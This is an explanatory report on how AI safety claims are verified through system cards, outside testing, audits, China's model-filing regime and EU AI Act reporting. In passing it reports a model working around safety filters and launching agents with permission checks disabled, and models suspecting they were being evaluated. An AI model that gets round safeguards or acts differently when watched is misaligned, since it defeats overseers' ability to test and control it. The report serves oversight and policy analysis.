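# Mandatory Model Filing and Voluntary Commitments as Ways to Verify AI Safety Claims

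## What does it take to verify an AI safety claim?

Companies that build advanced AI models make safety claims, which are public statements about how dangerous their models are and how they manage the danger. Governments learn about these claims mainly through legal requirements and voluntary commitments. Some laws require developers to give information to an official body. Elsewhere, officials rely on what the leading developers have promised to do and choose to publish. China, the European Union and the United States combine the two approaches in different proportions, but all three face the difficulty that a developer knows far more about its model than anyone it reports to.

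One example of a safety claim comes from September 2026, when the American developer Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with a transparency report, which gives a new model's uses, limits and safety test results. Developers usually call this a system card or model card. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross a danger threshold named CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

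The tests behind this conclusion gave mixed results. Experts planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help and scored that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. In a 16-hour exercise, biologists working with specialists in language models designed a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease experts from those of general microbiologists. On a task of designing RNA sequences, the model's average beat at least three quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was still below the threshold because the experts noticed that it rarely had a new idea, went along with poor plans, and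 confidently stated some figures that were guesses.

An outsider checking the claim would need the experts' transcripts, to see whether the model was weak or its users asked poor questions. They would need the model without its safeguards, to try again with better methods. They would also need to know whether Anthropic ran tests that it left out, and enough biology to judge the answers. It is also hard to tell from the text which version Anthropic tested. Anthropic wrote in its summary of findings that all the evaluations ran on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but explained a few pages later that the experts generally used an earlier version with the harmlessness safeguards removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it relied on are somewhat worse in that earlier version, so it is modestly less confident in its conclusion.

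Outside reviewers have tried to check the claim from the public evidence alone. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross CB-2. The reviewers cautioned that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. They also estimated that the people who attempted the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Their conclusion also depends on Anthropic's account being accurate and complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Even a careful reading of a developer's report falls well short of that, because it can only show that the argument is coherent.

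### Filing, licensing, commitments, evaluations and audits

A filing is information that a provider must by law give to an authority about itself, a model or a service. Licensing is stricter because nobody may offer the product until an authority approves it. The two can be hard to tell apart, since an authority that can refuse a filing can also delay a launch.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the developer to make. Developers make many of these promises in a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold called CB-2. The same threshold appears in a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California and European Union law, so a single test can serve both a voluntary commitment and a legal requirement.

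Outside evaluation means testing by people who do not work for the developer. For example, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio access to its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers chose their own methods and delivered preliminary findings after four days. With the external filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request in pre-release tests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that also refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the weakness was in a second layer of defence, which matters if someone gets past the filters.

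In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public evidence checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. According to Brundage and colleagues, that evidence can include the model's internals, records of how the company made its decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor can therefore check whether the company did what it said, which testing the model cannot show. Audits vary in how much the auditor must still take on the company's word.

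Outsiders can take part in testing without checking anything the developer has claimed. Anthropic worked with Frontier Design Group on the crop-disease exercise, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. This work is close to what the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, calls supplementation in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), in which outsiders lend expertise or capacity to the developer's own assessment. The Forum separates this from confirmation, in which outsiders examine how the developer reached its conclusion, and from robustness testing, in which they apply their own methods. In all three cases, the developer decides when to bring outsiders in and how deep their work goes.

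| | Who produces the evidence | Who sees it | Who checks it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The provider | The authority, and the public where the law allows | The authority, if it has the power and the staff | A legal penalty, where the law sets one |
| Licensing | The provider, sometimes with tests by the authority | Mainly the authority | The authority, before launch | Refusal or loss of permission to offer the product |
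| Voluntary commitment | The developer | Anyone, as far as the developer publishes | Nobody has a duty to | Damage to reputation, unless another law covers false statements |
| Outside evaluation | The tester, with the access the developer grants | The developer, and the public if the terms allow | The tester, within the agreed scope | The developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay or go ahead |
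| Independent audit | The developer, supplemented by the auditor's own tests | The auditor, while others get a report or summary | The auditor, against stated criteria | An adverse finding, whose force depends on who relies on the audit |

Many laws that impose such duties use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which developers they cover. US state laws set the threshold for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, at 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier AI by capability.

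### Six kinds of claim

Who can check a safety claim depends on what would make it true. Most of what developers file or publish falls into six categories: identity, process, test results, safeguards, security and internal use.

Identity claims concern who made a model, what it is for and which version is in service. They are often harder to verify than they sound. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but a customer sees only the answers and cannot compare the underlying models. The product's name also doesn't always identify the model that wrote an answer. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older Claude model replies instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*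 (2026).

A process claim is a claim that the developer followed its own safety framework. Anthropic, for example, has committed to testing its models regularly against catastrophic risk thresholds and publishing the results. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a system card, but only someone with access to internal records could tell whether the test results influenced the decision to release the model. This is a concern because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

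Claims about test results place a model below a danger threshold, as Anthropic's claim about CB-2 does, but developers sometimes report that a model has reached one. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Such an admission is easier to believe than a reassurance because it brings the developer extra obligations and no obvious benefit. Both kinds of claim depend on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. Help Net Security reported that the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model.

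A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from being misused, such as a refusal, a filter or an account ban. The claim to verify is that it works in the product as sold. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. Users can notice that the model blocks them less often, but somebody has to attack the system with skill and persistence to learn whether only false alarms were removed. The result goes out of date quickly because developers adjust safeguards after launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Anthropic doing this with an earlier model.

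Security claims are about protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or account bans. Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among the protections for Mythos 5.1. A detailed public account of those controls would help a thief, so outsiders can confirm less about security claims than about any other kind.

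The last kind of claim is that the company monitors how its own staff and systems use the model and reports serious incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring had detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks disabled. It put such cases at fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. To judge whether that figure is reassuring, a reader needs to know how much internal use went unmonitored and how reliably the monitoring detects problems. Testing the public product can't verify claims about internal use, because a developer may keep its most dangerous systems for itself.

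### Why publication alone does not verify

Transparency reports have become long and detailed, but developers still decide what goes in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on internal deployment, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling, and the card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

The developer chooses the tests. Anthropic plans to drop one that measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade manufacturers' screening, because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory. It has also changed which scores from the RNA task it emphasises. There is little cause for suspicion, since Anthropic disclosed both changes and gave sensible reasons, and Mythos 5.1 fully succeeded on only one of the ten pathogens in the DNA test. But readers have to take the developer's word that a test was uninformative, and they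 would have to do the same if the score had been embarrassing.

The developer also decides what the results mean. On both automated tests relevant to CB-2, Mythos 5.1 scored above a mark that Anthropic had set in advance for notable capability. That did not put the model over the threshold, because no test score defines CB-2 and the decision rests on judgment. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that verdict but asked what higher score would have changed it. Without an answer, an outsider can dispute the judgment but can hardly show it to be wrong.

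Verifying a safety claim also means checking its wording. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5, whose summary had described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" when the detailed analysis described it as "very low". Anthropic also withdrew the description of a grading change that was not yet in place when it produced the published scores. These were small errors, and the company fixed them openly.

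A more consequential dispute concerned the pace of AI research. The system card for Mythos 5.2 said the model had not doubled the speed of Anthropic's AI progress, which is one of the tests for a threshold in the company's framework. Mowshowitz objected that the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 2.28. One day after the release, Anthropic stated in papers for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be accurate, because the framework covers acceleration that the company will "observe or expect". But someone who read only the system card would have had the wrong impression of the company's position.

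More disclosure would help with some of this, but some of the evidence is confidential for good reasons. Details of how an attacker might build a weapon or defeat a filter are dangerous to publish. Anthropic removed many of its measures of research acceleration from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because it considers them sensitive. Test material can also lose its value once it is public. The RNA sequences are informative partly because they could not have been in any model's training data. Repeating a developer's tests is also hard. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that even then results vary from run to run.

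A developer can still share confidential evidence with an outside party. For CB-2, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* proposes that, at a minimum, an outside assessor should receive all the non-public data behind the decision, ask the company follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions about the risk. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in this way.

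## What does China's filing system require, and what does the regulator test?

In China, the government is the outside party that receives a developer's unpublished evidence. Before a company may offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public, it must file documents with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and give officials accounts for testing the model. The procedure is considerably stricter than the wording of the underlying law because the CAC built it on a registry it had designed for a different technology.

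### From a registry of algorithms to a review before launch

The registry dates from March 2022, when China's rules took effect for recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees. Article 24 required providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people to file their name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details within 10 working days of starting the service. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise infers from this deadline that the drafters intended a simple record of services already on the market.

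The public learned very little from the early filings. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked at the first thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022, and found that most were a single page of short answers. The microblogging platform Weibo described its "hot search" list as the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate, which an outsider could nearly have guessed. The CAC itself received more, including the name and source of each training dataset and a security self-assessment, but apparently not the code. It may also have lacked the expertise to use what it received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

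A second set of rules extended the same duties to deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and the CAC was preparing rules for generative AI. Its April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, a standard no chatbot could meet. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese academics objected publicly and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 were softer. On paper, they put generative AI under the existing filing procedure, since Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing introduced in 2022.

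In practice the CAC has added a second filing, creating what Chinese lawyers call a "dual filing" system. A company first completes the ordinary algorithm filing, which Bit Wise's sources described as largely a formality. If its product is a generative AI service for the public, the authorities then ask for a separate large-model filing, in which they test the model before launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had come first and that formal law-making might follow.

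### A filing step by step

The southern city of Guangzhou has published instructions for companies. In the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to filing and registration, the large-model filing has six steps:

1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and obtains the filing form.
2. It gathers the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
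3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's safety. If either falls short, the company revises the documents or the model in line with the office's feedback and submits again. Otherwise the office sends the filing on to the central CAC.
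6. The central CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical assessment. A company that passes receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes. A company that fails has to file again.

The main document is the safety self-assessment report. The company also submits its user agreement, its privacy policy, its rules for the workers who label training data, the list of keywords that the service blocks and the questions it used to test its model. It must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its moderation layer switched on and one with it off, so officials can see what the model itself would answer and what the filters catch. SecureBio needed the same kind of access to find the weakness behind GPT-6.2 Astra's filters.

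The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 described several rounds of testing and further training, continuing until the CAC was satisfied. Some had heard that the CAC uses outside agencies for the testing, but none could name one. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the paperwork, and practice may vary by province. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 entries in China's registries, reports that a filing usually takes two to five months.

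Companies that build a product on someone else's filed model face a lighter requirement, which Chinese regulators call registration. It applies to applications that call the filed model directly, for example through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Local cyberspace offices handle registration, and Guangzhou's does not ask for a safety assessment report. A registered application receives an online number instead of a filing number.

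Whether a company needs filing or registration depends on how much it changes the model. Chinese lawyers writing on the legal platform Mondaq explain that a company does not normally need a new filing to write prompts for a filed model or connect it to a company database. It does need one if it retrains the model so heavily that it controls a model of its own, or if it runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public. No published rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires a new filing, so a company would have some room to describe a dangerous modification as ordinary configuration.

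### What the national standard measures

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, describes in advance what a satisfactory self-assessment looks like. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is meant to support filing and registration. Its drafters included state laboratories, police researchers and companies that have to meet the standard, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

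The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

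To test for these risks, the standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk needs at least 20. The standard also calls for two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, ethnicity and gender. The second bank is a sensible precaution because a model could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

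| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
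| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

If an assessor samples 1,000 answers, the 90% rule allows up to 100 to fail. The sample gives only an estimate of the model's true pass rate, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 2 points either way. A model with a true pass rate of 88% would have about a 3% chance of meeting the rule, while a model at exactly 90% would meet it about half the time. A thousand questions are therefore enough to tell a fairly safe model from a clearly worse one, provided that the assessor draws them at random and grades the answers correctly.

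Because the score is an average, a model could get every question about one risk wrong and still pass both tests. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on incitement to subversion. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 points. The refusal test might not catch this either. It tolerates 15 wrong answers out of 300, and a sample from a bank of the minimum size would include only about 12 questions on any one risk. For political content this is mostly a theoretical worry, because officials would surely notice. It would matter more if the CAC used the same scoring for rare but catastrophic failures, where one wrong answer in a thousand could be too many.

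Users may see fewer failed answers than the 10% allowance permits. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter may still block many of those answers.

A larger limitation of the self-assessment, as of American system cards, is that the company supplies the test questions and grades the answers. Officials could correct for this in their own session with the test accounts, but no official document describes what they ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the session to centre on content control. Singer and Sheehan likewise report that specialised CAC teams focused on whether models respond appropriately to politically sensitive queries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's standard, considers it unclear how far anyone can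 enforce the standard's more demanding provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### Registration or licensing?

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and do not need a licence before they launch. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Zhang's account implies that the CAC mainly keeps a list. If Sheehan is right, it can decide which models the public may use, and it could one day apply that power to dangerous capabilities as well as to speech.

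The legal text supports Zhang, since Article 17 does not mention approval and refers back to a filing that companies could make after launch. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for the large-model filing, which they had taken clients through. They described officials testing models before release and sending them back for more training. One lawyer said it is not really possible to fail, since a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Until it passes, though, the company has no product on the market, and some companies could keep repeating the process for a long time. Bit Wise concluded that regulators can block a product that does not satisfy them.

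Later evidence also shows that the large-model filing is in effect a licence. Under the Guangzhou guide, the filing number depends on two technical reviews, and China's police now describe filing as an entry procedure. Zhang's description still fits the older algorithm filing, and it fits the registration of applications better than it fits the large-model filing. Part of the disagreement may have arisen because China's system has several procedures with similar names, and a lawyer's account depends on which one the client went through.

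### Scale and enforcement

The system has grown quickly. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications in total, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies file too. Apple's and Samsung's were among the seven on-phone AI services that completed the procedure in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree.

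This growth makes it harder to believe that the CAC tests every filing thoroughly. In 2024, when the CAC had accepted about 190 models, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling with the volume and was considering limiting the thorough review to high-risk models. In September and October 2026 alone, it completed 133 filings. The CAC may have hired more testers or automated the work, but it publishes nothing that would let outsiders judge how thorough the reviews are.

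The registries are unusually informative about the industry, and a government can use a system like this one to learn which companies are offering AI to its citizens. Qian used entries up to November 2025 to trace who was building generative AI in China, where and when. Private companies accounted for most of the models, and state-owned firms played a smaller part. China Mobile had filed three models and China Telecom five. Many public bodies had built narrow tools such as hospital assistants and legal question-answering systems. Qian also found a surge of applications about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and a surge of new models after about six months.

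The filing system depends on companies' willingness to file, and many had not. On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, with failure to file or register listed first among the seven targets of the opening phase, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to a CAC statement in Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). A similar campaign in 2025 had dealt with about 3,500 products by June, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Both totals cover every kind of violation, including missing labels on AI-generated content, so they do not show how many products were unfiled. The second phase targeted harmful content and dealt with 2,400 apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.6 million posts,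 according to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

Some of the companies without a filing had misunderstood the rules. The lawyers' Mondaq article describes one that added a question-answering feature to its app by calling a filed model. The company assumed that the model's filing covered the app, but the local cyberspace office disagreed. App stores now help enforce the rules. Huawei checks for filing and labelling when it reviews generative AI apps, and live products have to display the name and number of the model they use.

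During 2026 another part of the Chinese state, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, organised inspections of AI models and services that had already been filed or registered. On 6 December it announced that more than 60% of the companies it inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). More than 200 services had not implemented China's mandatory cybersecurity protection scheme. Some companies' privacy agreements did not match what they did with users' data.

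A filing can look complete even when the provider has not done the required work itself. The national standard expects a provider to train and test the workers who label its data and to keep records of both, but the police found that one leading model developer's suppliers handled all of this without its knowledge or supervision. The bureau also criticised most operators for spending their resources on reducing wrong statements by their models while lacking verifiable control over outputs and data. In its statement in ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), it called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". The police have an institutional interest in finding work for themselves, and the reports do not explain how they chose which companies to inspect, so the 60% figure may not hold for all filers. Even so, inspectors who visited companies found problems that reviewers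 of documents and test accounts had missed or tolerated.

### What stays outside the filing

A filing covers a family of models and mostly doesn't show updates within that family. In the data that Qian analysed, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, "DeepSeek", although R1 changed the world's view of Chinese AI. The law provides for changes to a filing, but the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records only one, alongside 133 new filings. The national standard leaves companies to reassess important updates themselves. Officials may still hear about these updates, since Bit Wise's sources described regular contact between the CAC and providers after launch. But the public cannot tell from a filing number whether anyone in government has tested the version now in service.

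The CAC publishes only the filings it has accepted, so unsuccessful ones are also missing from the record. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 large models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. Without a list of rejected models or of the changes officials demanded, outsiders cannot work out how often the review makes a model safer.

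Much of the most consequential use of AI requires no filing. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. Qian lists internal corporate systems, military research and overseas operations among the activities that the registries miss. Sales to businesses are a grey area. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, says that some lawyers consider a closed service for a few named corporate customers exempt, while others count any standard product sold to businesses in general as covered. Under these rules, a Chinese developer could train a model far more capable than anything it sells and use it to speed up its own research without filing it with the CAC.

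### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 2025 standard does not test whether a model could help to build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. Some of the 31 risks are related to these dangers. For example, an answer explaining how to make a nerve agent could count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering someone's health, and the model should refuse to give it. But the test only checks whether an answer contains prohibited content. It does not measure how much a determined expert could achieve with the model's help, the subject of Anthropic's claim about CB-2. The standard's provisions on backdoors and injection attacks cover protecting the model from hackers, and do not test whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

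Chinese authorities are aware of the gap. In September 2025 the standards committee behind the national standard published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it discusses loss of human control. It advises developers to keep such sensitive material out of training data. It also recommends that China establish an AI safety assessment system, so that system was still a proposal. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the science of measuring these risks is immature everywhere, so the CAC could not adopt a finished test from abroad.

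Other measures from 2025 and 2026 touch on these dangers but do not make them part of a filing. According to China Briefing, a draft standard would grade AI applications on five levels and across five areas of risk, including the physical world. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 would require a panel of experts to review the ethics of some research, such as work on highly autonomous decision systems, according to a legal review on Mondaq, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The panel would not test the finished model. A 2025 guide to emergency response covers cyberattacks, but Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes it as mainly a way to control content.

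The government's most direct step on cyber risk is an October 2026 proposal by two ministries to add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, including technology with which AI generates and mutates malicious code on its own. Open releases would get nearly automatic permission. Under the plan as the ministry describes it, no one has to test how dangerous a model is before its developer publishes it. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

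Developers may well test for these dangers on their own. In its July statement on the campaign, the CAC praised MiniMax for detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, so at least one company watches for this kind of misuse. For the most severe risks, though, outsiders have to rely on sources other than the filing, such as the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen Chinese companies announced around the time of R1's release, or tests of Chinese models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

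## What must be filed in the European Union and in US states?

The European Union and three American states make developers report on the catastrophic risks that China's filing system leaves out. Unlike the CAC, European and state officials do not have to test a general-purpose model before it goes on sale. They receive documents from the developer and can seek a fine if those documents are missing or false. Some cover little more than a product's purpose or a company's ownership, while others describe a model's risks in detail.

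### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates finished AI systems separately from the models inside them. A system counts as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 49 requires the provider of a system with an Annex III purpose to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use.

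Under Annex VIII, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must include in its EU database entry its contact details, the product's name and intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is on sale, and whether it is still available. The company must also upload its instructions for use and a declaration that the product complies with the Act. The instructions have to state how accurate the product is, so the database will contain some test results. Article 71 makes most entries public, but entries on policing and migration go into a restricted section, and those on critical infrastructure go into national registers.

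The Commission runs the database, but the Act does not require any official to verify an entry before it appears. National authorities can investigate later. The provider also chooses the central fact in the entry, the system's intended purpose. Article 3 (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. An outsider can still use an entry to catch a contradiction, for instance if it lists hiring as the software's purpose but the company's salespeople recommend the software for deciding whom to dismiss.

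Most of these providers also assess their own compliance. Article 43 allows this for every purpose in Annex III except biometrics, such as face recognition. A biometric system needs an assessment by an accredited outside organisation, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI in medical devices and similar products goes through the outside assessment that existing product law requires. But Article 49 doesn't cover those products, so the public database will consist largely of systems that didn't need an outside assessment.

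A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it serves an Annex III purpose. This exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task such as sorting applications into folders. It never covers systems that profile individuals. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempt systems, which would have spared companies some paperwork. The final amendments of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the requirement in a simplified form. Without it, the authorities would have had no list of exempt systems to check, and a company that misused the exemption would have been very hard to find.

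The database cannot yet serve as a guide to the market. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the same amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Notifying the Commission about the largest models

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the Act classifies them mainly by training compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out two thresholds. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

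A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. That is far below the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the California and New York laws, so a developer may have to notify the EU about a model that neither state's law covers.

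Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before it exists, much earlier than the public would.

The notification must include the information that shows the model has met the requirement, which in practice is mostly an estimate of compute. It does not have to include any safety test results. The provider may add arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds those arguments poorly supported, it rejects them and the stricter duties apply.

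Officials cannot see a training run from outside, and a company could fail to report one. Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could use the list to learn which models the strictest rules cover, but a model is listed because it is potentially dangerous, so inclusion does not mean approval.

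### The Code of Practice and the model report

Besides notifying the Commission, a provider of one of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, sets out specific steps for meeting them. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

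Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show by other means that it meets the same legal requirements, and it may have to answer more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework for the company and a model report for each model with systemic risk. The report goes to the AI Office, normally before the model reaches the market. It has to cover:

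- what the model can do, how the developer built it and how it differs from earlier versions;
- how the developer identified and tested the risks, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs;
- what safeguards and security measures are in place;
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion;
- reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

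The Code requires more than most system cards contain, especially about the developer's reasoning. A signatory must tell the AI Office what would change its own verdict, which is what Mowshowitz asked of Anthropic about Mythos 5.2. The Code also handles updates better than China's registry does, because a signatory must revise the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

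The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may omit sensitive details. Outsiders therefore depend on the AI Office to read the full reports critically.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

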